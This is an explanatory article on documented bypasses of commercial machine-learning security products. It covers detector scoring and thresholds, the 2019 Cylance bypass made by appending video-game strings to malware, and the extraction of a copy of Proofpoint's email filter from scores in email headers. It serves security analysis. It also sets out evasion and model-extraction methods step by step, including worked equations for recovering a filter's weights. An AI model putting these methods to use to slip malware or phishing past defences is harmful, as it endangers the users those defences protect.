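# Documented real-world bypasses of commercial machine-learning security products

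## What is a machine-learning security product, and what counts as defeating one?

A machine-learning security product is software that uses a trained statistical model to help decide whether an input is hostile. The input can be a program file, a web page, an email, or the face in front of a phone camera during an identity check. Antivirus companies adopted these models after new malware began to appear faster than analysts could write detection rules by hand, and makers of browsers, mail filters and identity services use them too. The model, called a *detector*, sorts inputs into benign and malicious, or into genuine and fake.

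Researchers and criminals have both got hostile inputs past a number of these products. A bypass proves different things depending on which part of the product failed, so it helps to look at the parts first.

### From file to verdict

Suppose an email arrives with an attached program named invoice.exe. When opened, the program copies the passwords saved in the browser and sends them to a stranger. The antivirus product on the computer has to classify the program as safe or malicious before it runs, even though no one at the vendor has ever seen the file.

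The product first turns the file into a list of numbers, each recording a *feature*, a measurable property of the input. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) lists the features used by EMBER, a 2018 research model that academics have long used as a benchmark. They include the file's size, the system functions the program imports, the presence of a digital signature, the randomness of the bytes in each part of the file, and counts of the web addresses and file paths in its text. For invoice.exe, the list might show no signature, one block of nearly random bytes (often a sign of compression or encryption), and imports for reading files and opening network connections. These traits don't prove that the file is malicious, since many legitimate programs share them.

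The model weighs the traits together and gives each file a *score*, here between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm adjusted the model on a large collection of files that people had already labelled, until it gave high scores to most of the malware and low scores to most of the clean files. The product counts a new file as malware if its score reaches a *threshold*. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, writes this condition as P(*m*) ≥ τ, where *m* is the file, P(*m*) its score and τ the threshold.

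Košťál and Jureček set the threshold for EMBER at 0.871. A product using that threshold would block a file that scores 0.93 but let it run if it scored 0.86. An attacker therefore has to lower the file's score from 0.93 by about 0.06, even if the file would still look suspicious to a human analyst.

Blocking is the simplest action. A mail filter may put a message in quarantine, and a product may pass doubtful cases to a person.

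### Signatures, rules and models

Older antivirus software worked mainly from *signatures*, which are fingerprints of known malware. A fingerprint may be a fragment of code or a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. A signature catches a malicious file only after somebody has analysed that file or a close relative. Kaspersky's undated white paper *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* explains why this stopped being enough. Small changes to a file break the match, and criminals set up servers that kept generating new variants, until hundreds of thousands of malicious samples were appearing every day.

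*Rules* are conditions that an analyst writes. A rule might block any unknown program that opens the browser's password store and then contacts an unfamiliar server. Such a rule uses data collected after the program starts, so it is slower to act but harder to fool by rearranging the file.

Models are useful mainly because they can catch malware that no analyst has seen. But they make mistakes that are hard to explain, and they become less accurate as malware and ordinary software change. Kaspersky shows the detection rate of a simple test model falling over the months after training. Commercial products combine signatures, models and behaviour rules because each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. Signatures take little computing power and are seldom wrong about known malware, models handle new files, and behaviour rules can still catch malware that the other two miss.

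Because of this mixing, many files never reach the main model. In Kaspersky's design, a quick first stage groups each file with similar ones. The product blocks the file if the whole group is malware and ends the scan if the whole group is clean. A trained classifier runs a heavier analysis only if the group contains both.

### The price of a false alarm

Setting the threshold low enough to block anything doubtful would also block many clean files. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which wrongly flags one clean file in a thousand, would block 1,000 of a million clean files. If it also scanned 100 malicious files and caught 93, it would raise 1,093 alarms, and more than nine in ten would be false.

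Those figures are close to EMBER's. According to its developers, the original model caught about 93% of malware at a false-positive rate under 0.1%, and 98.2% at a rate under 1%. So a more aggressive threshold catches about five more of every hundred malicious files, but it also blocks up to 9,000 more clean files per million.

No vendor could sell a product with EMBER's 0.1% false positive rate. Kaspersky warns in its white paper that even one false positive in a million clean files can have serious consequences for users, and independent tests suggest that the industry comes close to that rate. AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) gives an industry average of 2 false detections on 1,223,746 clean files in a test of home products in May and June 2026. A 0.1% rate would have produced over 1,200.

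False-alarm counts vary by vendor, from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda in AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), which covers a different set of clean files. Even products that share a detection engine can have different counts, because their makers choose different settings, exception lists and cloud services. The testers add that a vendor can easily get a high malware score if it doesn't mind false alarms, so a detection rate given without a false-positive rate may mislead.

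An update that Microsoft sent to its Defender antivirus on 30 April 2026 shows the damage a false positive can do. *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that Defender began to treat trusted DigiCert certificates, which Windows uses to check secure connections and software, as a Trojan, and deleted them from some machines. Some users thought they had been hacked and reinstalled their operating systems. The fault was in a signature rather than a model, but that difference is unlikely to matter to a customer whose computer is broken.

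This pressure encourages vendors to set lenient thresholds, which let borderline malware through, and to keep exception lists (or allowlists) of software that the product should leave alone. These lists prevent many false alarms. In a malware test from March 2026, AV-Comparatives (2026) notes that false alarms can rise when a computer is offline, because the product cannot consult the vendor's list in the cloud. Kaspersky also switches off its region-specific classifiers for groups of files that contain too many popular clean programs, and leaves those groups to other methods. But malware that resembles exempted software may be exempted too, and researchers identified a mechanism of this kind as central to the Cylance antivirus bypass.

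### Evasion, extraction and access

*Evasion* means changing a malicious input so that the detector passes it while it still does its harm. Preserving the harm is the hard part with software, because a careless change breaks the program. *PhantomCall* reports that 147 of 1,706 altered malware samples (8.6%) no longer behaved like the originals when run in a sandbox, a sealed test computer. An evasion that works against a deployed product is a *bypass*. A *universal bypass* is one in which the same change works for most malicious inputs without being tailored to each. It is far more dangerous because anybody can reuse it.

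*Model extraction* means recovering a detector's parameters or rules, or training a copy that imitates it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field from the US standards institute NIST, that extraction is usually a step towards other attacks, because whoever holds the model can plan them in private. Sometimes the model is already on the attacker's computer, as with the phishing filter inside Chrome. Attackers without direct access to a model can also train a close imitation. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies that agreed with 11 real antivirus products 97.43% of the time, though they warn that high agreement alone doesn't show that a copy has found the product's exact dividing line between malicious and harmless.

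The remaining terms describe what the attacker can see. With *white-box access* the attacker knows the inside of the model, including its structure and parameters. With *black-box access* the attacker can submit inputs and look at outputs, and that is all. (Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for the range in between, such as knowing the features but not the parameters.)

An attacker with black-box access may see the product's score or only its verdict. If the product reveals its score, an attacker who edits invoice.exe can see the score fall from 0.93 to 0.90 and know that the edit helped. If it reveals only a verdict, both versions come back as "blocked" and the attacker learns very little.

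### The model, the component and the whole product

A headline that researchers "beat" a security product can mean at least three things. They may have beaten a copy of its model, one component of the real product, or the complete product with all its layers turned on.

In the invoice.exe example, the attacker has defeated the product only once the passwords leave the victim's computer. The attacker may edit the file until a home-made copy of the detector scores it 0.40, but the genuine model may still score it 0.90 because the copy was imperfect. Even if the genuine model passes the file, a signature may match code that the edits left unchanged. If the file passes every check on its contents, the behaviour monitor may still stop the program when it tries to read the passwords.

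The gap between these outcomes can be very large. *PhantomCall* altered the internal structure of Windows malware and got 85–100% of samples past three research models. The team then scanned 5,029 of the altered files with real antivirus engines:

| Target | Altered files that got through |
|---|---|
| Three research models | 85–100% |
| ClamAV (signatures only) | 74% |
| Microsoft Defender | 18% |
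| Norton | 17% |
| Bitdefender | 14% |

The researchers attribute the commercial engines' results to their multiple layers, including behavioural analysis. It is doubtful that behavioural analysis contributed, because the researchers scanned the files without running them, which left no behaviour to analyse. The commercial figures therefore measure only the file-scanning component, and the complete products might well have stopped more. Even so, the scan missed roughly one altered file in six.

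Košťál and Jureček found a similar pattern. Of the malware that EMBER had originally detected, 92–98% evaded it after being altered, while most of the ten leading antivirus engines they tested resisted the altered files well. They ran those engines through VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with about 70 antivirus engines. They caution that these versions may lack features of the products that customers buy, such as cloud-based analysis, so a VirusTotal result is evidence about only one component of a product. They didn't check whether the altered files still worked as malware.

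Commercial products are not necessarily safe from this sort of attack. Košťál and Jureček also report that the developers of MalwareTotal, one of the attack tools they used, claimed evasion rates of 93% and 99% against two unnamed commercial antivirus products. Whether an attack that works on a research model also works on a product seems to depend on the attack and the product.

Outside antivirus, the layers can look quite different. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's defence against spam as a funnel with four layers. It checks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for abnormal behaviour, and finally for forbidden content. The content models that academic papers usually attack are in the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four layers and, if blocked, usually can't tell which one was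 responsible. The automation layer is also meant to stop the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

A product can also fail when its model works correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the software that resizes images before a model receives them. The resizing turned the original picture into a different one, which the model then labelled correctly.

### A ladder of evidence

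Published cases also differ in how close they come to real harm, and it is useful to think of four rungs.

A test on an extracted model ranks lowest. It can be precise and easy to repeat, but it doesn't show what the rest of the product would have done. A test on the live product partly shows this, but only for one version with one set of settings, on a day the tester chose. Criminal use shows that somebody outside a laboratory thought the attack worth trying. Confirmed loss ranks highest and requires evidence that money or data went missing because the check failed.

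Bypasses on higher rungs do more harm but are often measured less well. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020, but the figure doesn't include how many worked. Losses are even harder to measure. In a later case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had got fake driving licences verified through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud, but that sum covers the whole scheme.

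Vassilev and colleagues class the best-known bypasses, the attacks on Cylance's malware model and Proofpoint's email filter, as researchers' demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild. The table arranges these and the other main cases by the highest level each reached.

| Case | What the evidence concerns | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's phishing filter | The model inside the browser | Test on an extracted model |
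| Cylance antivirus | The malware model | Test on the live product |
| Proofpoint email filter | A copy of the model, then the real filter | Test on the live product |
| Malware from a trained language model | A commercial endpoint product in a test setup | Test on the live product |
| Commercial phishing-page detector | Real phishing pages that left it uncertain | Criminal use |
| ID.me face check, 2020 | Attempts, with successes unknown | Criminal use |
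| ID.me and the New Jersey case | Fake licences that passed verification | Loss, on the prosecutors' account |

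## How did strings from a video game make malware look safe to Cylance?

Cylance was a Californian company that sold antivirus software built around a neural network, a model made of layers of weighted sums. It sold the software to businesses as CylancePROTECT and to home users as Smart Antivirus. Two outsiders reverse-engineered the product shortly after BlackBerry bought the company for $1.4 billion.

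Cylance told customers that a good model would free them from constant updates. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company retrained its models only about every six months. In a test that Cylance commissioned, a 2015 version of its software detected malicious programs that first appeared in 2016 and 2018.

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, who ran Skylight Cyber, a small Sydney firm, showed that text copied from a video game could make Cylance's model rate most malware as safe. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, for its article *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the analysis, bypass and write-up took them about a week. He said their real target was the idea of relying on AI alone. They picked Cylance because it was well known and easy to download, after failing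 to get CrowdStrike's product.

### Getting a score for any file

*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that Skylight Cyber's researchers first needed to see how Cylance's product rated a file. They turned on verbose logging, which makes a program record its actions in detail, and found a score in the log for each file the product had checked.

The researchers tested Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool that takes passwords from a Windows computer's memory. They had changed a single byte of it, and the product scored it −852. By trying other good and bad files, they worked out that scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most benign. (EMBER's scale runs the other way.) Cylance (2017) had already described the scale in a blog post as running from −1 to 1, with positive scores for benign files, but the log gave the researchers the score of any file they tested.

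The score of −852 was a good result for Cylance, because changing one byte is enough to defeat the simplest signatures. The researchers estimated that catching the altered copy put Cylance ahead of more than half of its competitors.

They then read the product's code. Cylance had obfuscated it to make it hard to read, but they could still follow its structure. The model was stored in encrypted form inside one of the product's files, and they could get the key from the code that loaded it. They expected to spend days or weeks decrypting and studying the model, but then noticed that one of the product's code libraries contained a function that took a program and returned its score.

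So they wrote a small program that called this function and passed it the still-encrypted model. For the altered Mimikatz, the function returned −0.852764, the figure in the log divided by a thousand. They could now score as many files as they liked and watch each step of the calculation.

### From 7,000 features to one number

The scoring code first extracts properties from a program file. Some are simple, such as the number and names of the file's sections, the blocks that make up a Windows program. Others need some processing, such as the count of imported functions that the program could use to inject its own code into another program.

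The code then compares each property with values stored in the model. For example, a program file normally has a timestamp recording when it was built, and the code checks this against 3,523 date ranges. Each range has an instruction to raise or lower particular entries in the list of features, and a timestamp outside all the ranges has its own instruction. Thousands of lines of such comparisons produce a list of 7,000 numbers, which is the only information about the file that the main model receives.

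Three matrices, which are tables of weights, turn the 7,000 numbers into one. The first produces 256 intermediate values, each a weighted sum of all the features. The second combines these into another 256 values, and the third reduces those to a single score. After each multiplication the code applies an *activation function*, a curve that squeezes large values into a narrow range and lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. In symbols:

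h₁ = f(A·x)  
h₂ = f(B·h₁)  
score = f(C·h₂)

Here x is the list of features, f is the activation function, and A, B and C are the matrices. Together the matrices hold about 1.86 million weights (7,000 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256).

Ashkenazy and Zini observed all of this directly, but they inferred how Cylance had produced the matrices, and said so. They supposed that the company had gathered a huge collection of files, measured far more than 7,000 features and kept the most informative, then tried many network designs and discarded the weaker ones. The researchers, who said they were not AI experts, also thought the matrices were a simplified approximation of a larger network, made to run faster. But the matrices may well have been the trained network itself, since an ordinary neural network of this type consists of exactly these multiplications and activation functions.

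Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features and that the company trained it on about a billion files. The 4 million could be the pool from which Cylance chose the 7,000 features in the reconstruction, though nobody has confirmed this.

### The exception list

After the main model scored a file, a second mechanism could override the score. Cylance called the entries in this mechanism *centroids*. They worked much like entries in other vendors' exception lists, except that each centroid covered a whole family of similar files.

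To apply them, the product computed another list of features for the file, rescaled so that each value lay between −3 and +3. It helps to imagine the file as a point in a space that has one dimension for every feature. A centroid is another point in that space, placed where a typical member of the family would be, and the product measured the straight-line distance between the two:

d = √Σ(xᵢ − cᵢ)²

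In this formula, xᵢ is the file's value for feature i and cᵢ is the centroid's. A file with the same values as the centroid has a distance of 0. If the distance was under a set limit, the product treated the file as a member of the family and applied the family's verdict, safe or malicious, regardless of the main model's result.

The researchers could only speculate that the mechanism existed because the main model had made some embarrassing mistakes and a team short of time had needed a quick fix. Cylance's patents partly support this. *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wolff and Wallace, 2019) describes a boundary that separates malicious files from clean ones, with some files inevitably falling on the wrong side. The method looks for clusters that contain files wrongly classified as malicious but no known malware. It draws a region around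 each cluster, defined by a centre and a radius, and reverses the classification of files inside it. If a region grows too large, the method splits it into smaller ones.

Cylance first filed for that patent in September 2016, nearly three years before the bypass, so the mechanism as a whole was not a last-minute patch. *Artefact Classification Using Xenospace Centroids* (Beveridge, Buckingham and colleagues, 2020), an application that Cylance filed in December 2018, notes that retraining a model takes substantial resources, whereas engineers can deploy or change a centroid quickly. The mechanism looks like a planned tool for quick fixes, and any particular entry may have been as hurried as the researchers imagined.

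In 2020, malware researchers Filar and Raff considered putting centroids around false positives, and listed the radius of the region around each centroid as an open question. A small radius might not cover the next version of the same clean program, while a large one could include malware.

Ashkenazy and Zini considered making malware resemble an exempted program closely enough to fall inside the region, but gave up the idea because the distance depended on thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. They found a different use for the list, which held only a few dozen named centroids, including one named after a popular online game.

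The researchers reasoned that the game had presumably set off enough false alarms to need an exception. If Cylance had later retrained the main model with the game among its clean examples, the model might have learned to treat anything typical of the game as a sign of safety. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not check this, but they could test whether adding strings from the game to malware made the model rate it as safe.

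### Why strings were the weak feature

A *string* is a run of readable text inside a program, such as an error message or a menu label. Cylance's code hashed every string in a file and looked up each hash in a large table inside the model. Every match changed the list of features, and many of the 7,000 features depended on these matches.

The researchers decrypted the table, but it contained only hashes, which can't practically be turned back into the original text. They could see that certain strings counted in a file's favour, but not what those strings were. They needed text to try, and the game was the natural place to look.

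Strings are also far easier to manipulate than most of the other features. To reduce the number of sections in invoice.exe, the password-stealing program from the earlier example, an attacker would have to rearrange the program without breaking it, then start over with the next program. Adding text is easier because Windows loads the parts of a program that the file's header describes and ignores anything added after them. Invoice.exe would still copy the victim's passwords with a few thousand words from a game at the end of the file, but the product's scoring code read those words as part of the program.

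Ashkenazy and Zini bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of text from its main program, and added all of it to the end of their altered Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to 999, almost the highest possible, although they had not expected much from such a crude method.

The researchers compared the text's hashes with the table and cut the 5 MB to the roughly 60 KB that the model recognised, a little over 1% of the original. The smaller set still worked on most files, although the product continued to detect some of them despite their much improved scores.

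The strings could outweigh a file's suspicious traits without removing any of them. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has only one weighted sum, in which negative values indicate malware, and that the suspicious traits of invoice.exe contribute −3. If the attacker adds 400 recognised strings worth +0.02 each, the sum rises by 8 to +5. Tanh, a common activation function, converts the sums before and after the change into scores of −0.995 and +0.9999. Cylance's real network had many such sums in two layers, but the same thing can happen there.

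The published scores point to Cylance's main model as the cause, although press reports tended to blame the exception list. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, for instance, attributes the bias to programmers who had whitelisted the game's files. If the altered malware had fallen inside an exempted region, one would expect the product simply to exempt it. Instead, the scores moved by different amounts for different files, as a weighted sum does when some files carry more evidence against them than others. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1000 to 545, while Mimikatz reached 999.

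It is less clear why the model favoured the game's text. In September 2019, the researchers named the game as Rocket League and added that many others, such as Fortnite, worked just as well. This weakens their original explanation a little. If almost any big game worked, the model had probably learned to treat games in general as safe, and the exception for one of them may have been another result of Cylance's trouble with games rather than the cause of the bias. Rocket League and Fortnite also run on versions of the same software, Unreal Engine, so they may simply share a lot of text.

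Permeh told Vice that a model trained on clean files learns the attributes of those files, and that it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness" of some attributes. This would explain the bypass without an exception list. Ashkenazy thought the bias came from false alarms on games, and expected Cylance to struggle to remove it without bringing the false alarms back. Both explanations could be true, and Cylance has not published the training records that could show how much each contributed.

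### How many files got through?

After Mimikatz, the researchers tried other well-known hacking tools, then the ten most common malware families of May 2019, as listed by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* names Emotet, Trickbot and Zeus among the malware they tested.

The summary of their post gives a success rate of 100% for the ten, but the body says that "almost all" of them went from extremely malicious to friendly. Both may be true, since all ten could have passed while one or two reached only a middling score. The safest reading is that the method worked on all or nearly all of them.

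The larger test used 384 malicious files from online repositories, and at least five different success rates have since circulated. Two come from the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. The table shows what each figure most likely refers to, with file counts calculated from the percentages.

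| Reported rate | Where it appears | What it most likely measures | Files out of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Over 83%" or about 84% | SecurityWeek, Vice | Strings added once | 321 or 322 |
| About 85% | CERT Coordination Center | The same result, rounded | 321 or 322 |
| 88.54% | Skylight Cyber | Strings added several times | 340 |
| Close to 90% | Skylight Cyber, SC Media | The 88.54%, rounded up | 340 |
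| 50% | Cylance, through the CERT Coordination Center | Cylance's internal test | Not applicable |

The first four rates therefore come from two versions of one experiment. In the first, 321 or 322 of the 384 files got past the product, since only those counts give a percentage that a reporter could describe both as over 83 and as about 84. Adding the strings repeatedly raised the count by 18 or 19, to 340 files (88.54%), and the product still caught the other 44. The researchers don't explain why repetition helped, but each further match presumably changed the file's features again.

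The average scores changed in the same way. The 384 files averaged −0.92 before any alteration, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding the strings once raised the average to 0.63, and adding them repeatedly raised it to 0.75. The reports give two pairs of scores for Mimikatz, −852 to 999 and −799 to 998. These probably come from two copies of the tool, since the first pair belongs to the copy with the altered byte.

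Cylance's 50% is the rate at which the company succeeded in creating bypasses during internal testing, according to the CERT Coordination Center, and can't be derived from the 384 files. CERT does not report how many files Cylance used, how it chose them or which parts of the product it had switched on, and any of these could explain the lower figure. Incentives may also matter, since a company benefits from a low bypass rate for its own product and a small security firm seeking attention benefits from a high one.

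The gap between the two rates matters less in practice than it seems. The CERT Coordination Center judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate, because the method doesn't require rewriting the malware. An attacker with a copy of the product could also test each altered file privately and send out only those that passed. Neither rate is a good estimate for malware in general, because the tested files came from online repositories and are not a random sample of what customers encounter.

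### Was it a universal bypass?

The vendor's position changed over a few days. It first told SecurityWeek that it was investigating whether the bypass was real or whether the researchers had misconfigured the product. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) then confirmed an issue that could get malware past "the anti-malware component of the product". On 21 July, as it announced a fix, it said that the technique got past one of the anti-malware components in certain circumstances and was "not a universal bypass as reported".

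Integrity360, a reseller, reprinted a longer version of Cylance's explanation as *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure*. It says that an attacker could manipulate one type of feature to make the model reach a wrong conclusion "in limited circumstances", which it doesn't specify. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, calls the researchers irresponsible for publishing without warning the company, but he too reads its reply as an admission that the problem was real.

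The researchers and Cylance disagree partly over what "universal" means. The researchers meant that they could apply the same simple change to almost any malicious program. Cylance seems to have taken the word to mean getting past the whole product, where other components might still stop a file that the model had passed.

The researchers have the better case on how broadly the bypass worked. The same block of text, not tailored to each file, got more than 80% of files past the model, which meets the usual definition of a universal bypass. "Almost any" is somewhat generous, since the product still caught about one file in six after the text was added once. At Cylance's own figure of 50%, calling the bypass universal would be debatable.

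It is harder to judge how deep the bypass went. Besides computing scores, the researchers ran altered files on virtual machines (simulated computers) with Cylance installed, and nothing stopped them. According to Vice, they wanted to see whether the product would notice the malicious behaviour after the strings had fooled the model, and it did not. These tests are stronger evidence than the file scans in *PhantomCall*.

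But the post reports these runs just after the first trials with known malware and hacking tools, before the test on 384 files, and it doesn't say how many files were run or how the product was configured. The settings could matter a great deal. Integrity360's notice advises customers to turn on two other components, memory protection and script control, and set them to block threats, which implies that some customers were running the product without them. If the virtual machines lacked them too, a fully configured product might have stopped some of the files. Mimikatz would have been a good test of memory protection because it reads passwords out of memory.

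Permeh also objected that Cylance did not depend on the model alone. He told Vice that the product used signatures and hand-written rules as well, although the AI took precedence in detection. That concession partly supports Ashkenazy's view that the product failed because nothing double-checked the model's conclusion. WannaCry, for example, was two years old and among the most studied malware in the world. The added text did not change its code, so a signature for a fragment of that code should still have matched. WannaCry's score of 545 comes from the model and does not prove that the whole product let it run. But if signatures came second to the model, a good score could have been enough for the product to allow it.

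On this evidence, the researchers had a universal bypass of Cylance's malware model and had also bypassed the complete product in at least one configuration, with an unknown number of files. The vendor's correction has had little influence on how others record the case. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, still describes it as a universal bypass and lists both the business and home products as affected.

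Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the bypass's effect on a product depended on how much weight the product gave to its model. He thought that Symantec and Trend Micro relied on AI too little to be at risk. He suspected that Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable to the same process of analysis, though probably not to the same method. He and Zini had not tested any of these four vendors' products.

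## How was a copy of Proofpoint's email filter built without seeing the model?

In September 2019, less than two months after the Cylance bypass, two security consultants trained a copy of Proofpoint's model using the scores that the email filter wrote into the emails it checked. They then used the copy to find out which words made an email look safe. The filter ran on mail servers, so an outsider could neither open the model nor call its scoring function. Skylight Cyber had been able to examine Cylance's model directly because the product had installed it on the researchers' own computer.

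The consultants were Will Pearce and Nick Landers of Silent Break Security, a firm that tested clients' defences with simulated attacks. In *42*, a talk at the DerbyCon security conference, Landers and Pearce (2019) discussed how the people who run such attacks could use machine learning. The code for the talk is called Proof Pudding. Its introduction, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), describes it as a tool for stealing scored data and creating a "copy-cat model for abuse".

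### Scores in the headers

Every email carries *headers*, lines of technical information that mail programs normally hide, such as which servers the message passed through. Proofpoint's filter added headers that included scores from its spam analysis. Proofpoint included these scores on purpose. According to its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), customers used them to see the filter's results in other software that handled the email later. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on evasion, nevertheless calls this a data leak.

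Normally only the recipient of an email can read its headers, but Proofpoint's advisory describes how an attacker could get them without an account at the target company. The attacker would write to an address there that did not exist. A filter without the right setting would still score the email and pass it to the customer's mail server, which would find no such recipient and return an error message containing the headers with the filter's scores.

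*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems published by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the researchers' work in five steps. They found the filter's scores in email headers, collected many more by sending emails through the filter, trained a copy on these, used the copy to find words that influenced the scores, and wrote emails for the real filter based on those words.

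The headers held several scores, and the researchers chose "mlxlogscore" for the copy to predict because it was correlated with the filter's other scores, including those for spam and phishing. It usually fell between 1 and 999, and a higher score meant a safer email.

MITRE says only that the researchers sent "many emails". The online repository *Proof-Pudding* (moohax, 2019), which Pearce published under a screen name, totals 20.1 MB. Millions of emails would hardly fit in that, so if the repository holds the full data set, the researchers probably used thousands or tens of thousands.

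### How three emails can reveal a model

A small example shows why scored emails give so much away. Suppose a filter looks only at the words "meeting" and "prize". It gives every email the same starting score, adds or subtracts a fixed amount each time one of the words appears, and blocks the email if the total is below 450. The attacker knows the form of the calculation but not the three numbers in it:

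score = b + w₁·m + w₂·p

Here m and p are the number of times "meeting" and "prize" appear, b is the starting score, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two words. The attacker sends three emails and reads the scores in their headers:

| Email | "meeting" | "prize" | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 500 | Delivered |
| B | 1 | 0 | 560 | Delivered |
| C | 0 | 1 | 380 | Blocked |

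Email A gives the starting score, 500. Email B adds one "meeting" to Email A and scores 60 more, so w₁ is 60. Email C adds one "prize" to Email A and scores 120 less, so w₂ is −120. The attacker now has the whole model and can calculate the score of any email without sending it. Adding one "meeting" to Email C would raise its score to 440, which is still too low, but adding a second would raise it to 500 and get the email delivered.

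The three emails don't have to be this simple, because each scored email gives one equation, and three equations are generally enough to find three unknowns. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general rule that an attacker needs d + 1 scored inputs to copy a simple model like this one with d features. A filter that gave a weight to each of 10,000 words would need 10,001 emails, provided they differed enough from one another.

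Many models convert the total, s, into a probability between 0 and 1 using the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This gives no protection, because the attacker can reverse it with s = ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, a probability of 0.88 corresponds to a total of about 2. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) introduced this method of extracting models by solving equations and extended it to neural networks, where the result may be only a good approximation.

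### Why a number is worth more than a verdict

If the filter in the example had returned only its verdicts, the attacker would have seen "delivered", "delivered" and "blocked". The attacker could have learned from these that "prize" can get an email blocked, but not whether "meeting" is worth 60 points, 6 points or nothing, because emails A and B both got through.

To find a word's weight, the attacker would have to take a blocked email and keep adding the word until the verdict changed. In this example, the verdict would change after the second "meeting". That would show that two uses of "meeting" offset one "prize" and that one use doesn't, which still leaves a range of possible weights. Narrowing the range takes more emails, and the attacker has to repeat the process for every word of interest.

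*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that Tramèr and colleagues could still extract models that returned no confidence values, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. At that rate, the 10,001 emails could become about a million, which a mail server's operators would be far more likely to notice.

*Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021) also teaches professional attackers that more detailed model output is more useful to them. It ranks a label alone as "good", a label with a score as "better", and scores for several labels as "best". It lists Proofpoint's email headers among the places to look for scores.

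Removing the scores from the headers would therefore slow copying but not prevent it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* points out that anyone can send email to a filter and learn the filter's yes-or-no decision from whether the message arrives.

### From the example to a working copy

Pearce and Landers trained a neural network on the emails and their Proofpoint scores, because they did not know the formula behind the scores and so had no equations to solve. A copy like this can predict the scores well even if its structure is quite different from the original's.

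The network received each email as a *bag of words*, a list of the words in it that ignores their order. "The bank called you" and "you called the bank" are identical in this form. This description of an email is crude, and the real filter may well have used information that the copy lacked, such as the sender's address. The researchers could have held some of that information constant by sending every email from one account, but it isn't clear from MITRE's description whether they did.

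An imperfect copy can still be useful to an attacker. The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix's *Case Studies Page* (2020), a forerunner of ATLAS, distinguishes stealing a model, which yields a copy about as accurate as the original, from replicating it, which usually yields a less accurate one. It cites the Proofpoint attack as an example of using a replica for reconnaissance. In the two-word example, a copy might put the weights at +40 and −90 instead of +60 and −120, but the attacker would still know which word to add and which to avoid.

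The copy also let Pearce and Landers test changes in private. A neural network has no single weight for each word, so the simplest way to measure a word's influence is to add it to various emails and see how the predicted score changes. MITRE says the researchers used an algorithm to find revealing samples but doesn't describe the algorithm. It lists "calculation" and "tyson" among the words that raised the score, and "software" and "unsub" among those that lowered it.

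"Unsub", presumably from "unsubscribe", would understandably count against an email, but "tyson" is harder to explain. The real filter may have given higher scores to emails containing it, perhaps because the name was common in the legitimate business mail used for training. The effect could also be an error in the copy. If "tyson" appeared in only a few of the collected emails and all of them scored well for other reasons, the network may have learned to associate the name with high scores.

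The last step, testing on the real filter, can separate these possibilities. It can also reveal how far the copy's predicted scores are from the real ones. The inaccurate copy in the example would predict a score of 450 for an email with one "prize" and one "meeting", just enough for delivery, but the real filter would give it 440 and block it. Because the real filter returned its score in the headers, each failed test would also give the attacker another example for improving the copy.

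Adding words to an email can't break it the way a careless edit breaks a program, but the recipient still has to believe the email. A fake payment request full of irrelevant words may get a good score from the filter but persuade nobody. Harvey Mudd College's *Developing Tools for Testing Adversarial Attacks Against Natural Language Classifiers* (2023) describes a student project, sponsored by Proofpoint, on malicious text that gets past the company's models but stays readable.

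Some attackers avoid the problem by hiding their changes. Microsoft (2026) reports a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. Attackers don't need a copy of the model for this, since anyone can guess that words about money make an email more likely to be blocked. A copy is more useful for finding words that affect the filter in ways nobody would guess.

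### How much of the filter did they beat?

Published accounts differ in how strongly they describe the result. MITRE says the researchers created malicious emails that received better scores from the real system, "hence bypassing it". AVID goes further and says the emails went undetected. The case's entry in the CVE list, a public register of software flaws that MITRE also runs, says only that an attacker can write emails that get "preferable scores".

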